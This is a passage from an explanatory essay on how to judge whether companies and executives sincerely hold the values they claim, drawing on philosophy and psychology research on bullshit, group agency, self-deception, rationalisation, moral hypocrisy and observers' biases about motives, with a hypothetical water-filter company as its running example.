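But the marketing director may never have asked himself what the managers care about. Suppose he tried three slogans on customers, one about taste, one about safety and one about clean water for everyone, and chose the third because it sold the most filters. He would have printed it whether it was true or false. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, and distinguished it from lying because the speaker is indifferent to the truth. Stokke broadly accepts the distinction but says a bullshitter is indifferent to the question under discussion, and so may be careful to say only true things while dodging what he was asked. A company that answers a question about lead with accurate figures about its donations would fit this account. Both philosophers accept that someone can lie and bullshit at once.

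Whether the marketing director was lying or bullshitting affects what an investigator should expect to find. If he was lying, he had an opinion about the managers' motives that contradicted the slogan, and he may have put it in writing. If he was bullshitting, his files may contain a lot about which slogan sold best but nothing about whether it was true. So the absence of an incriminating message wouldn't show that he believed the slogan.

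Some false value claims don't seem to deceive anyone. A company that has just dismissed a third of its staff may announce at the next meeting that people are its greatest asset, when everyone in the room knows the managers don't think so. Stokke counts such bald-faced lies as lies by dropping the intention to deceive from the definition. On this account, the speaker wants everyone to accept the statement as common ground, which means treating it as settled for the purposes of the conversation. Unnsteinsson's *Authentic Speech and Insincerity* argues instead that bald-faced lies are inauthentic assertions and not really lies. On either view, employees who nod along have not shown that they believe the claim.

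### Who means it when a company speaks

The chief executive can be sincere or insincere about what she thinks, but the claim on the box uses "we", and the people that word refers to may not agree.

One view is that only people can be sincere, much as Friedman held that only people can have responsibilities. This view allows for mixed cases. If the directors don't believe the claim and a trusting press officer passes it on, he is sincere and they have used him to deceive the public. But the view is harder to apply to a pledge that stays in force for thirty years, long after everyone who made it has left.

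In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend another view, that an organisation can have attitudes of its own, which its members need not share. These attitudes depend on how the organisation combines its members' judgements. Suppose three directors of the filter company are deciding whether to give the city the test results. The board's rule is to do so if the treatment plant would mean cleaner water and the company could survive the loss of sales.

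| | Would the plant mean cleaner water? | Could the company survive? | Should it hand over the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three directors think the company shouldn't hand over the results, so the company keeps them if the directors vote on that directly. If they instead vote on the two questions and let the rule decide, the company hands the results over. It then makes some sense to say the company has a commitment to clean water that most of its directors would not have acted on by themselves.

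On this view, "we put clean water first" could be a sincere claim if the company's rules gave clean water that priority, even if nobody on the board felt strongly about it. Without such a rule, even a devoted board might not be entitled to make the claim on the company's behalf. Outsiders can also check a company's rules more easily than its directors' motives.

Most accounts of sincerity depend on what speakers consciously believe or take themselves to feel, but a voting rule has no beliefs. Calling a company sincere in this sense therefore means little more than that its claim matches the way it makes decisions. That is useful to know, but the directors can repeal the rule or ignore it when sales are at stake. The beliefs of the people who made or approved the claim seem more relevant to blame, but the rules are probably a better guide to what the company will do after those people leave,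 provided that people follow them.

### A sincere claim about an idle value

The chief executive believes that she believes her statement, assents to it and presents herself as she sees herself, so she is sincere on those accounts. Yet if she had lost all interest in clean water ten years ago, she would have made the same decisions about the village filter, the lead limit and the test results. The value she places on clean water is idle, meaning that it makes no difference to what she does.

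Someone can also act on a value he believes he lacks. Imagine a founder who tells everyone that he is only in it for the money, and believes it. He hands over his test results when the city asks for them, and he sells a filter for village wells at a loss, which he calls market research. Concern for clean water seems to guide much of his conduct, but if he told a customer that he cared about it, he would think he was lying.

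So a judge needs separate tests for sincerity and for influence on conduct. To find out whether the chief executive is sincere, the judge can ask what she says in private and whether she has ever honestly examined her own record. To find out whether the value influences her, the judge can look at cases where it conflicted with her self-interest and ask what she would have done without it. A judge who is satisfied that she is sincere still has good reason to check for influence, especially if Schwitzgebel is right that people tend to have poor knowledge of the attitudes most central to their self-image.

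Which test matters more depends on the decision. A journalist who wants to call the chief executive a liar needs evidence about what she believed. An engineer considering a lower salary to work for clean water can take her at her word, but should still ask why the company dropped the filter for village wells.

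## Allowing for self-deception and rationalisation

For ten years the filter company's chief executive has put sales ahead of clean water while believing she puts clean water first. She is intelligent and made all these decisions herself, so it isn't obvious how she could have been wrong about her priorities for so long, or how an outsider could tell her from a liar.

### Fooling oneself

Deceiving someone normally takes two people. For example, a salesman knows that a filter leaks and deliberately persuades a customer that it doesn't. If the salesman and the customer are the same person, two problems arise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) calls the static and dynamic paradoxes. The static paradox is that the self-deceiver would have to believe, at once and in full awareness, that the filter leaks and that it doesn't. The dynamic paradox is that to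 trick herself she must know what the trick is, and knowing it should keep her from falling for it.

Intentionalist philosophers hold that self-deceivers act on purpose, and most of them avoid the paradoxes by dividing the mind. Some divide it over time. The encyclopedia describes an official who does something illegal, destroys the records and forges diary entries, knowing that she will probably forget doing so. When investigators arrive a year later, the diary persuades her that she is innocent. She never believes that she is guilty and that she is innocent at the same time. Others divide the mind at a single moment. In the boldest versions, one part of the mind has its own beliefs and intentions and deceives the rest. Donald Davidson required only a boundary that keeps conflicting attitudes apart.

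Few people deceive themselves as the official does. Self-deception more often seems to happen immediately, as when a philosopher reads an accurate and damning rejection letter and still thinks her article is excellent. Hidden parts of the mind would explain such cases, but then we would have to explain what those parts are. If the chief executive's mind is divided in this way, part of her knows the truth and is keeping it from the rest.

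The philosopher Alfred Mele thinks people can deceive themselves without secretly knowing the truth or planning the deception. People say "unless I am deceived, I left my keys in my car" when they mean only "unless I am mistaken". Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, recalls telling his son that some keys were on his desk when they weren't. He deceived his son in the sense that he caused a false belief, but he didn't intend to and didn't know the truth himself. People can deceive themselves in the same way if a desire affects how they handle evidence.

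Mele describes several ways people can deceive themselves without first believing the truth. After a journal rejects his article, Don hopes that the referees were wrong and decides that they misunderstood a complex point. Weeks later he rereads their comments and sees that they were right. Sid is fond of a classmate who refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, but he concludes that she is playing hard to get. Ann tells herself that thinking about the evidence of her husband's affair would be a waste of time.

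Mele reports an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that shows the pattern. She had 161 students read an article alleging that caffeine gave women a breast disease whose advanced stages were associated with cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among men, whom the article didn't threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When the article described a milder danger, the difference among the women disappeared. The heavy consumers may have searched harder for flaws or read less carefully, and neither would require them to intend to fool themselves.

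The encyclopedia lists six conditions that Mele considers jointly sufficient for entering self-deception:

1. The belief that the person acquires is false.
2. She treats relevant evidence, or what looks like relevant evidence, in a way that her motives bias.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence she has at the time supports the opposite belief better.
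5. She consciously believes that there is a significant chance that the opposite is true.
6. She reaches the belief through reflective, critical reasoning, and is wrong to think that she is directing this reasoning properly.

Mele added the last two conditions in response to critics. The chief executive has no conscious doubts, so she doesn't meet the fifth. She may still be self-deceived, because Mele offers the conditions as sufficient for self-deception, not necessary. The fifth condition still matters to investigators. An email in which a manager wonders whether the company really puts clean water first doesn't prove that he was lying when he said in public that it did, because someone deceiving himself might write the same thing.

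Critics ask why desires bias belief only some of the time. Many people want to be rich, for example, but don't believe they are. Mele answers that people take the most care to avoid the mistakes that would hurt them most. The encyclopedia's example is Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that exploited farmers produce it. Wrongly believing that the farmers are treated well would do him little harm, while wrongly believing that they are exploited would deprive him of a pleasure, so he needs less evidence to believe they are treated well. If Mele is right, the filter company's managers will probably be accurate about their bank balance, since an error could leave them unable to pay wages. They are more likely to be wrong about how much they care about clean water, because that mistake harms other people.

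### Finding the reasons afterwards

Self-deception can consist of little more than looking away. Rationalisation takes more work, because the person has to come up with reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, give the example of a woman who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. It goes in steps:

1. She wants the money, so she favours the conclusion that she needn't point out the mistake.
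2. She looks for something that would justify this conclusion.
3. Her wish for the money also lowers her standards, so weak reasons satisfy her.
4. She accepts several: the seller is a fool, he sold her wet newspapers last week, and everybody keeps extra change. None of them mentions that she wants the money.

Suppose a woman is given too much change and rationalises keeping it. She would have thought it plainly wrong for a stranger to do the same, but she isn't lying about her reasons. Schwitzgebel and Ellis count something as a rationalisation only if the person accepts, at least weakly and for a time, that the reasons support the conclusion.

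Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion isn't wrong in itself. Suppose a group that represents ice cream makers publishes a study finding that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to people's lives. A sensible reader will assume the study is bad and look for the flaw. This isn't rationalisation, because the reader has good grounds for suspicion. By contrast, the newspaper buyer's wish for $19 isn't evidence about what she owes the seller.

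Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose two tests for rationalisation. The chief executive kept the test results from the city on the ground that pipes leak, so a treatment plant wouldn't help. The first test is whether she would have been just as confident without the argument about pipes, either finding another argument or giving up on arguments. The second is whether she would have found the argument good enough if she had no sales to lose. If the answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no, there is a strong case that she was rationalising.

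Neither test is decisive. The first would miss rationalisers who give up a conclusion when they can't find a halfway plausible argument for it. The second would miss a rationaliser who happened to find a good argument. Her argument about the pipes may have been one, since pipes do leak and an impartial engineer might have agreed with her.

Psychologists can sometimes run such a test on groups. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe an experiment in which participants assessed Black and white college applicants who had either good test scores and mediocre school records or the reverse. Participants who scored high on a measure of prejudice tended to give Black applicants lower assessments. They also tended to say that test scores mattered more than school records when the Black applicant had low test scores, and that school records mattered more when he had a mediocre school record. Any one participant's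 view of admissions would have sounded reasonable, so the bias shows only when the two groups' answers are compared.

### Whether rationalising is useful

In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) argues that rationalisation's bad reputation is undeserved. He uses the word narrowly, for cases where a person acts, then invents beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopts them. His example is a baby who crawls to a ledge and pulls back by instinct. She had no belief about heights, but if she then concludes that heights are dangerous, she has learned something true from her own behaviour. Instincts, habits and social norms contain useful information that nobody reasoned out, and on Cushman's theory rationalisation makes it available to reasoning.

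A value claim could then begin as an invention and become true. Suppose the filter company sells filters to villages at a loss because a junior manager misread a price list. A journalist asks why, and the managers say they care about the villages. If they come to believe this, they may start to care, and set the next price accordingly.

Researchers dispute how often people change their minds in this way. Cushman cites an experiment in which researchers tricked participants into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations. Participants then gave the destination they thought they had chosen a higher rating. A commentary printed with the article notes that the average rise was 0.08 points on a six-point scale, and argues that rationalisation is rare and reasoning common.

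Ellis and Schwitzgebel reply in another commentary that Cushman has left out the most typical kind of rationalisation. The newspaper buyer finds her excuses before she walks away with the money, and might have given it back if she had found none. She uses them to give herself permission to act selfishly, and it isn't clear how Cushman's theory about learning from past behaviour would explain them. They also make her hard to argue with, because showing that a reason is false can change someone's mind if it is their real reason, but if it is only a cover they will find another.

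Both points affect how the city should deal with the chief executive. If the city refutes her argument about pipes, she may just make a new one about maintenance. But if she needs a plausible excuse to withhold the test results, the city might get them by answering all the likely excuses before she commits to one.

### Reasoning as a performance

The philosopher Jason D'Cruz thinks that rationalisers know more than these accounts suggest. His main example, in *Rationalization as performative pretense* (2014), comes from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood has promised his dying father that he will look after his half-sisters, and plans to give them £3,000. His wife Fanny objects that this would rob their little boy. Together they halve the sum, then replace it with a yearly payment to the sisters' mother, and then with an occasional £50. John finally decides that he owes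 them only neighbourly kindness.

D'Cruz identifies three methods in the conversation. The Dashwoods use considerations that only seem relevant, such as how cheaply the women can live. They give real considerations too much weight, as when they treat a modest gift as a threat to their son's future. They also rely on claims that are hard to check, such as Fanny's remark that people live forever once somebody has to pay them an annuity.

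Because the Dashwoods aren't stupid, D'Cruz doubts that they simply believe all this. He thinks they are pretending to deliberate, without attending to the pretence. They know that their reasons don't establish their conclusion, in the sense that they would recognise this if they stopped to consider it. The pretence still guides what they do and feel, so John might be sincerely outraged if somebody accused him of breaking his promise. It can also collapse when somebody questions it. A meat-eating student in one of D'Cruz's classes argued that vegetarianism was immoral because other plant-eating animals would starve if humans ate only plants. Another student ended the argument by asking whether he really thought so.

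In *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, D'Cruz distinguishes rationalisers, who have settled on an answer and only pretend to inquire, from Mele's self-deceivers, who try to find out the truth but do it badly. He suggests thinking of rationalisers as bullshitting themselves, in Frankfurt's sense, because they care more about whether their story sounds right than whether it is.

If it seems odd to say that people can pretend without noticing, D'Cruz is willing to call what they do "pretense-like" instead. His view also depends on judging that the Dashwoods are too clever to be fooled, but clever people do sometimes believe bad arguments that suit them. Probably some people who rationalise are pretending and others are biased inquirers who believe their own arguments. If a chief executive is pretending, a direct question from someone she respects should work quite well, but if she is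 a biased inquirer, she will answer with a confident argument.

### Persuading oneself first

Self-deception puzzled the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, because an animal that is wrong about the world ought to do worse than one that is right. Discover's *Lying to Yourself Helps You Lie to Others* explains that natural selection shouldn't have produced self-deception unless it gave our ancestors some advantage. Trivers proposed that it helps us deceive others. Someone who believes a falsehood doesn't have to hide the truth, as a liar does, and so is less likely to give himself away by fidgeting or hesitating.

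The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019). They gave 288 people an intelligence test and placed each in an anonymous group of four. They then told half the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The other half didn't yet know about these interviews. Before the interviews, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers.

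People who expected to have to persuade someone put their chances at 62.0 percent on average, compared with 57.8 percent for the others. The true average had to be 50 percent, so both groups were overconfident, and expecting to persuade made it worse. The 4.2-point difference was barely statistically significant, and was not significant without one unusually pessimistic participant in the comparison group. A second experiment with 400 people, in which the averages were 60.8 and 54.4 percent, makes the result more believable.

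To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers varied it at random by showing each persuader a ball from one of two virtual urns. People in the top two had a 75 percent chance of seeing a black ball, and everyone else had a 25 percent chance. Some people therefore got misleading good or bad news, which made them more or less confident than others who had done equally well. In the interviews, persuaders could say only one sentence, stating their chance of being in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the interviewers' estimate of that chance by about 0.32 points. Most of the effect remained after the researchers accounted for the number people stated, which suggests that the way people spoke also influenced the interviewers.

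In an earlier working paper, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) also looked at why people became more confident. They found weak evidence that the effect was larger among people who thought confidence helps in an interview, and no sign that people were trying to avoid feeling guilty about lying. They call "self-deception" a useful metaphor because they didn't show that anybody held two contradictory beliefs.

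In 2020, Soldà and colleagues found a smaller effect in an experiment with 600 online workers who had to convince others in writing that they had done well on a test. Both experiments concern people's opinions of their own ability. Company managers also have to argue for positions, such as that their product is safe or that a regulation is too strict.

Debating competitions are closer to this. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021; published in 2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. The organisers randomly assigned each debater to argue for or against a motion, such as one regretting free movement within the European Union. After 15 minutes of preparation, but before the debate, the debaters estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true and how likely their side of the motion was to win in most of the other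 rooms. They also divided money between two charities, one of them linked to the motion. Honest estimates again increased their chance of a prize.

| Experiment | Belief or choice | Average difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, first experiment | Chance of being in the top two | 4.2 percentage points | 0.23 |
| Schwardmann and van der Weele, second experiment | Chance of being in the top two | 6.4 percentage points | 0.32 |
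| Soldà and colleagues | Number of correct answers out of 31 | 0.65 answers | 0.11 |
| Debaters | Truth of facts that help one side | 7.2 percentage points | 0.26 |
| Debaters | Strength of one side's case | 5.9 percentage points | 0.23 |
| Debaters | Money for a charity linked to the motion | 0.1 of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.05, not clearly different from zero |

The debaters' figures are gaps between two opposing sides, so each side moved about half that far from a neutral view. An hour of hearing the other side's arguments did little to close the gap, and prizes ten times larger for accurate estimates didn't clearly reduce it. Experienced debaters were less biased about the facts, but as biased as the others about the strength of their case. The tournament judges predicted all this, so knowing about the bias doesn't seem to have got rid of it.

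These effects are real but modest. Fifteen minutes of preparation moved people a few points on a 100-point scale, which is too little to conclude that anyone who argues for a position ends up believing it. A press officer who has defended the filter company every working day for ten years may have moved much further, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. The charity result also suggests caution about inferring values from beliefs, because arguing for a side changed what debaters thought was true more clearly than it changed where they sent money.

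### The coin and the closed envelope

Psychologists use "moral hypocrisy" for the motive to appear moral while avoiding the sacrifices that being moral requires. The best-known evidence for it comes from experiments that Daniel Batson and colleagues published in 1997. In one, 20 participants each assigned one task to themselves and another to a stranger. One task offered a chance to win raffle tickets and the other was dull. The instructions said that most people thought it fairest to give both people an equal chance, for instance by flipping a coin. The experimenters provided a coin and left each participant to decide alone.

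Ten people flipped the coin, and nine gave themselves the better task. With a fair coin, a result at least that favourable would happen only about 1% of the time. Batson thought self-deception might explain it. Someone who hasn't decided beforehand what each side means can see heads, conclude that heads meant the better task, and still think of themselves as having let the coin decide.

But nobody saw the coins land, so the nine may have fooled themselves, or they may have flipped again until they won, or ignored the result and known that they were cheating. In four later studies with 320 participants in all, Jan-Erik Lönnqvist and colleagues found that people were more willing to let a coin decide when they could fudge the result. This suggests that at least some hypocrites know what they are doing, because someone who sincerely meant to obey the coin would have no use for the chance to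 fudge.

The philosopher Maureen Sie has objected to reading Batson's results as proof that people care only about seeming moral, since they might care enough about morality to deceive themselves about their motives. The design can't exclude this because it records who got the better task, but not what each person was thinking. Ten coin flips for raffle tickets are also weak evidence of how common hypocrisy is.

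People can also avoid facing the harm their choice does to others by not finding out about it. The economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested this in 2007. When participants chose between $6 for themselves with $1 for a stranger, and $5 for each, 74 percent chose the equal split. In another version, participants knew that they would get $6 or $5 but not which choice was better for the stranger. They could click a button to find out for free, but 44 percent didn't. Among those whose payoffs were in fact the same as in the first version, only 38 percent chose the equal split.

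A 2023 meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues combined 22 articles, with more than 6,500 participants, on experiments in which people could avoid learning how their choice would affect somebody else. About 40 percent avoided this information even though it was free, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone had it. People who chose to look behaved more generously than people whom the experimenters told, which fits the idea that some of those who stayed ignorant wanted an excuse, though others may have been hurried or incurious.

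The filter company's managers may reveal more about their motives by avoiding information than by making false statements. If a laboratory offers to test for free whether cartridges last six months and the managers decline, they can keep recommending replacement every three months without lying. They can even be sincere when they say they know of no reason to change the advice.

### Signs to look for

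The most useful sign is that the reasons change while the conclusion stays the same. The chief executive first says the city can't have the test results because pipes leak. When engineers show the pipes are sound, she says the data are too old, and when they offer to accept old data, she mentions customer privacy. This is what Ellis and Schwitzgebel would expect if none of these was her real reason. But someone with three good reasons will also mention a second after losing the first. It helps to ask whether her confidence fell at all when each reason failed, and whether she had mentioned the later reasons before she needed them.

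Another sign is a standard of evidence that changes to suit the speaker's interests. The company may call a small study conclusive when its own filter does well, but worthless when a rival's filter does well. An observer has to check that the two studies are otherwise alike, since the second might really have been worse. People often don't notice when they do this, as when physicians think that gifts from drug companies influence other doctors more than themselves.

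D'Cruz's three methods for reaching the answer one wants are also worth looking for: irrelevant arguments, minor worries given more weight than everything else, and predictions that nobody can check. But honest people also use weak arguments, especially when they have to explain a decision at short notice, and an honest forecast about a new treatment plant may be impossible to check for years.

Failing to ask an obvious question is suspicious if the answer would have been easy to get, relevant and possibly unwelcome. Otherwise it means little, because every company leaves most questions unasked. An observer should find out who knew the information was available and whether the company usually collects that kind of information. A failure to test cartridge life is more suspicious if managers test everything else than if they test almost nothing.

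Someone may also avoid scrutiny, or drop an argument as soon as a friend asks whether they really believe it. This fits D'Cruz's account, but a nervous person with a good case may also back down, and liars avoid scrutiny for other reasons. Holding firm doesn't prove honest reasoning either. D'Cruz notes that fanatics often keep beliefs they can't justify, and he thinks the best rationalisers eventually lose all awareness that their story is false.

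A well-made rationalisation may show none of these signs, and the conclusion of even an obvious one may still be right. The city's engineers can make it harder for the chief executive to rationalise by asking her, before they investigate the pipes, what result would persuade her to hand over the data. If she names one and they find it, she will have to hand over the data or explain why that result no longer persuades her.

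## Correcting for the errors observers make

If the chief executive can fool herself about why she withheld the test results, the city's engineers can also be wrong about her. They can't see her motives, so they infer them from what she does, what she gains and what they already think of people who run companies. Psychologists call this kind of inference a motive attribution and have found several ways it can go wrong.

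### Discounting

Suppose the filter company gives a thousand filters to a flooded town. If nobody reports the gift, an observer who hears of it will probably conclude that the managers were worried about the families, because it is hard to see why else they would have done it. If television crews film the delivery, publicity would explain the gift just as well, and the observer will be less sure that the managers were worried. Psychologists say that people are discounting when they rely less on one explanation of an act because they can see another that would be enough.

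Discounting is sensible up to a point. Suppose the observer thinks that half of all companies have managers who care about flood victims. If only those managers would give filters away privately, a private gift shows that they care. If every company would give filters away on television, the observer who sees a televised gift should still think there is a one-half chance that the managers care. The observer should lower that estimate only if caring managers would be less willing than others to give on camera.

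People discount a donor's altruism even when she has no money or reputation to gain. Lin-Healy and Small (2011), in *Cheapened altruism*, showed 201 people, mostly students, the profile of a donor to a leukaemia charity. Participants rated the donor 5.36 out of 7 on traits such as kindness and generosity if she had never known anyone who died of the disease, but 4.89 if it had killed her best friend. They also thought the bereaved donor less likely to give used clothes to charity or money to a homeless person. In a second study, participants judged the bereaved donor's motives to be more selfish, though they also thought her more loyal.

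A founder who started making water filters after his brother died of cholera might lose credit in the same way. Some of that would be reasonable. His loss explains why he cares about water in particular, so his work on filters is weaker evidence that he would help a homeless stranger. But his loss also makes it easier to believe him when he says he cares about clean water.

### Tainted altruism

In some experiments, people thought worse of someone who did good for selfish reasons than of someone who did no good at all. This goes beyond discounting, which should at worst leave a donor with no credit. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reported four such experiments. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated two of them in *The tainted altruism effect*, with 501 Americans who resembled the national population in age, sex and ethnicity. They preregistered the replication, recording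 their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

Participants read about Frank Mulberry, who owns a chain of department stores and spends several million dollars because he knows the good publicity will bring in customers. In one version he gives the money to a children's hospital, and in the other he buys advertising. Some participants were also reminded of what he could have done instead. In the donation version, he could have bought advertising and given nothing to charity, and in the advertising version, he could have got his publicity by donating the money. The table shows how much participants liked and approved of Mulberry, on a scale from 1 to 9.

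| What Mulberry did | Without a reminder | With a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Gave to a children's hospital | 5.28 | 6.56 |
| Bought advertising | 6.76 | 5.58 |

Without the reminder, giving to sick children lowered Mulberry's score by about a point and a half, a large effect for such experiments, but the order reversed when the reminder was included.

Newman and Cain's explanation relies on counterfactuals, or thoughts about what might have happened instead. According to *Tainted Altruism*, people who read about a self-interested donation imagine it without the self-interest and conclude that the donor could have been more altruistic. People who read about a purely selfish act don't spontaneously ask whether the person could have been kinder. The reminder prompts the comparison they would otherwise miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal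 Gain* describes a similar result for the clothing company Gap, which was donating half of certain profits. Participants rated Gap poorly when reminded that it kept the other half, but more highly if they also considered that it didn't have to donate anything.

The effect might also cost charities money. In the other experiment that Alcala and colleagues repeated, participants imagined running either a charity or a corporation and had to hire a promoter. They could choose Daniel P., a profit-making fundraiser who resembles Dan Pallotta, or someone who charged less but raised less. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up more money to avoid Daniel P. than those who imagined running a corporation. The choices were hypothetical, and the main analysis left out 149 people who failed a comprehension check or answered inconsistently. When the researchers included those people, participants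 still rated Daniel P. as less moral in the charity version.

The experiment shows that people's approval of Mulberry depends on which alternative they happen to have in mind, and that they pick a different kind of alternative for a donor than for an advertiser. None of this shows that people misread his motive, because both versions of the story made it explicit that he wanted customers. No participant called the donor worse than the advertiser either, since each read about only one.

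### Benefits that people seek and benefits that they get

Mulberry gave to attract customers, but many people gain from a good deed without having done it for that reason. Carlson and Zaki (2018), in *Good deeds gone bad*, tested whether observers care about the difference. Participants read about people who did good deeds, such as a woman who gave blood. Some read that she did it in order to get a gift card, impress her friends, feel good or help somebody in need. Others read that the same outcome happened as a result of her giving blood. Participants then rated the person from −5, extremely selfish, to +5, extremely altruistic. These are the averages from the second study, which had 406 participants.

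| Benefit | It happened as a result | It was the reason for acting |
|---|---|---|
| Material, such as a gift card | 2.66 | −0.96 |
| Social, such as impressing friends | 2.65 | −0.48 |
| Feeling good | 3.22 | 2.89 |
| Helping somebody else | 3.25 | 3.80 |

People rated a blood donor about half a point lower when she received a gift card or her friends' admiration without seeking it than when she helped somebody else. When she gave blood to get the reward, the difference was more than four points. Another group rated people who did something neutral, such as going to the cinema, at 0.32, so giving blood for a gift card seemed more selfish than watching a film.

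Participants sensibly applied the usual distinction between a motive and a side effect, but Carlson and Zaki had told them which was which. Someone who sees new customers arrive at a Whole Foods charity day doesn't know whether the store gave the money to attract them, and could mistake a generous manager for a selfish one.

### Taking undeserved credit

Newman and Cain's account doesn't explain why people compare a self-interested donor with a purer one. Alcala and colleagues found a clue when they added a question about deception. Participants rated Mulberry's deceptiveness at 5.06 out of 9 when he gave to the hospital and 3.36 when he bought advertising, although he didn't lie to anyone in either story.

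*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) proposes that people reserve praise, trust and status for good deeds that require a sacrifice. They also assume that anyone who does a good deed is claiming those rewards, unless there is a sign otherwise. They see someone who claims the rewards without making a sacrifice as a cheat, and they judge cheating more harshly than doing nothing. If this is right, people who openly admit what they stand to gain should not be judged this harshly.

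Hafenbrädl ran six experiments with 4,732 participants in all. One used a story from Newman and Cain, in which Andy volunteers only because he wants to date Kim, the manager. Participants rated his morality at 4.63 out of 9 if Kim ran a homeless shelter and 5.33 if she ran a coffee shop. When Andy told Kim at his interview that he was there only because he wanted to date her, the ratings were 5.07 for the shelter and 5.09 for the coffee shop. His honesty removed the gap partly by lowering his rating in the coffee-shop version.

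A story about a drug company supports the theory more clearly. Alex is raising money for a drug that she expects to earn her company $7 million, and she also plans to give it free to poor people in developing countries.

| What Alex plans and tells investors | Moral rating out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Plans to give the drug away, and mentions this but not the profit | 6.32 |
| Has no plan to give the drug away, and mentions the profit | 7.45 |
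| Plans to give the drug away, and mentions both | 7.99 |

Once Alex was open about the money, her charitable plan counted in her favour. In another experiment, a resort owner who had cleaned a beach to please tourists got better ratings if he kept quiet about the cleanup than if he advertised it.

In the last experiment, which used real money, some participants refused to give a bonus to charity until they were offered a larger payment for doing so. Other participants, who knew this, then decided how much of 30 cents to entrust to them. They entrusted 5.6 cents less than they had before knowing anything about the person if that person announced the donation without mentioning the payment, and 2.6 cents less if the person admitted to the payment. They entrusted 4.6 cents less to people who had simply refused to donate, which is too close to 5.6 to show that concealing the payment reduced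 trust more than refusing to donate. They trusted people who had donated at once, with no extra payment, no more than people they knew nothing about. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show whether the people who held out for a payment would have been worse partners.

Hafenbrädl took the idea from research on hypocrisy. Jillian Jordan and colleagues found in 2017 that people blame a wrongdoer more if he has condemned the same wrong in others. They argue that listeners take condemning a practice as a sign that the speaker doesn't engage in it. Wrongdoers who condemned a practice but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves largely escaped the extra blame. If the chief executive attacks a rival for hiding its lead tests, people will probably infer that her own company publishes everything. They should check, because she could make the same attack while leaving many of her own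 company's results unpublished.

Stating one's own good motive can also arouse suspicion. In *Charity or Solidarity?*, Trenfield, Szanton and colleagues report seven studies from 2026 in which 1,690 participants in all judged people who gave $100 out of either generosity or a sense of justice. When the experimenters stated the motive, participants thought the generous donor was warmer than the just one and, in some studies, more moral. When donors stated their own motives on a web page listing gifts, participants thought the generous donor was less moral, less competent and more intent on improving their reputation than the just one. Participants rated both kinds of donor worse when the donors stated their own motives than when the experimenters did.

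Trenfield and colleagues suspect that people are warier of claims to be generous because they know generosity wins praise. Their studies included no donor who gave without stating a motive, so they can't separate the effect of naming a virtue from the effect of mentioning the gift. The donors were also invented, so the lower ratings don't show that people who claim to be generous are less sincere. Trenfield and colleagues suggest that charities encourage donors to talk about justice, and a company's publicists can take the same advice. A statement on the filter box that clean water is everyone's right may provoke less suspicion than one about the company's generosity, but it is no better evidence of what the managers want.

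### Excess cynicism

When Carlson and Zaki's participants knew nothing about a donor's motives or benefits, they assumed the best and rated such donors at 3.27, about the same as people whose deeds had benefited only others. But Critcher and Dunning's *No good deed goes unquestioned* (2011) reports four studies in which people who reflected on selfless behaviour tended to reinterpret it as self-interested. They did not search selfish behaviour for selfless motives in the same way. When participants learned that selfless behaviour was common, they saw more self-interest in it.

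People may also overestimate how much others care about pay. Kaplan, a test-preparation company, surveyed 486 people who were planning to apply to law school. 64 percent said they were pursuing law because it appealed to them intellectually or had always interested them. Only 12 percent thought this was true of their peers, and 62 percent thought their peers were pursuing law for the money. If the applicants told the truth about themselves, they were much too cynical about each other. But they may have been flattering themselves, in which case their opinion of their peers could be closer to the truth.

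Heath (1999), in *On the Social Psychology of Agency Relationships*, quotes this survey and then tests the idea more carefully. He asked 74 business students to rank eight motives for working, such as pay, job security and learning new things, first for themselves and then as they thought Citibank employees would rank them. Only 22 percent put pay, benefits, security or praise at the top of their own list, but 85 percent expected the bank's customer service staff to do so. On average, they predicted that the staff would rank pay first, but the staff had ranked it seventh.

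The students could win $10 for accurate predictions, and 12 percent of them did. If they had all assumed that other people were like them, 62 percent would have won. In a second study, students still overestimated other people's interest in pay and similar rewards after Heath allowed for their tendency to claim the more admirable motives for themselves. His measure of accuracy has a weakness, because he compared the predictions with what the staff said about their own motives, and people may well rank pay lower on a questionnaire than they do when making decisions.

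In *The worst-motive fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) gave 323 people one of four stories about a character with both a good and a bad motive for the same act. In one story, a politician wants to hire a computer engineer both because he has lost his job and because he could send her opponent's supporters messages giving the wrong voting day. He refuses to send the messages, so she can either give him ordinary work or hire a hacker who will mislead the voters. Participants tended to expect the character to act on the motive they rated as worse.

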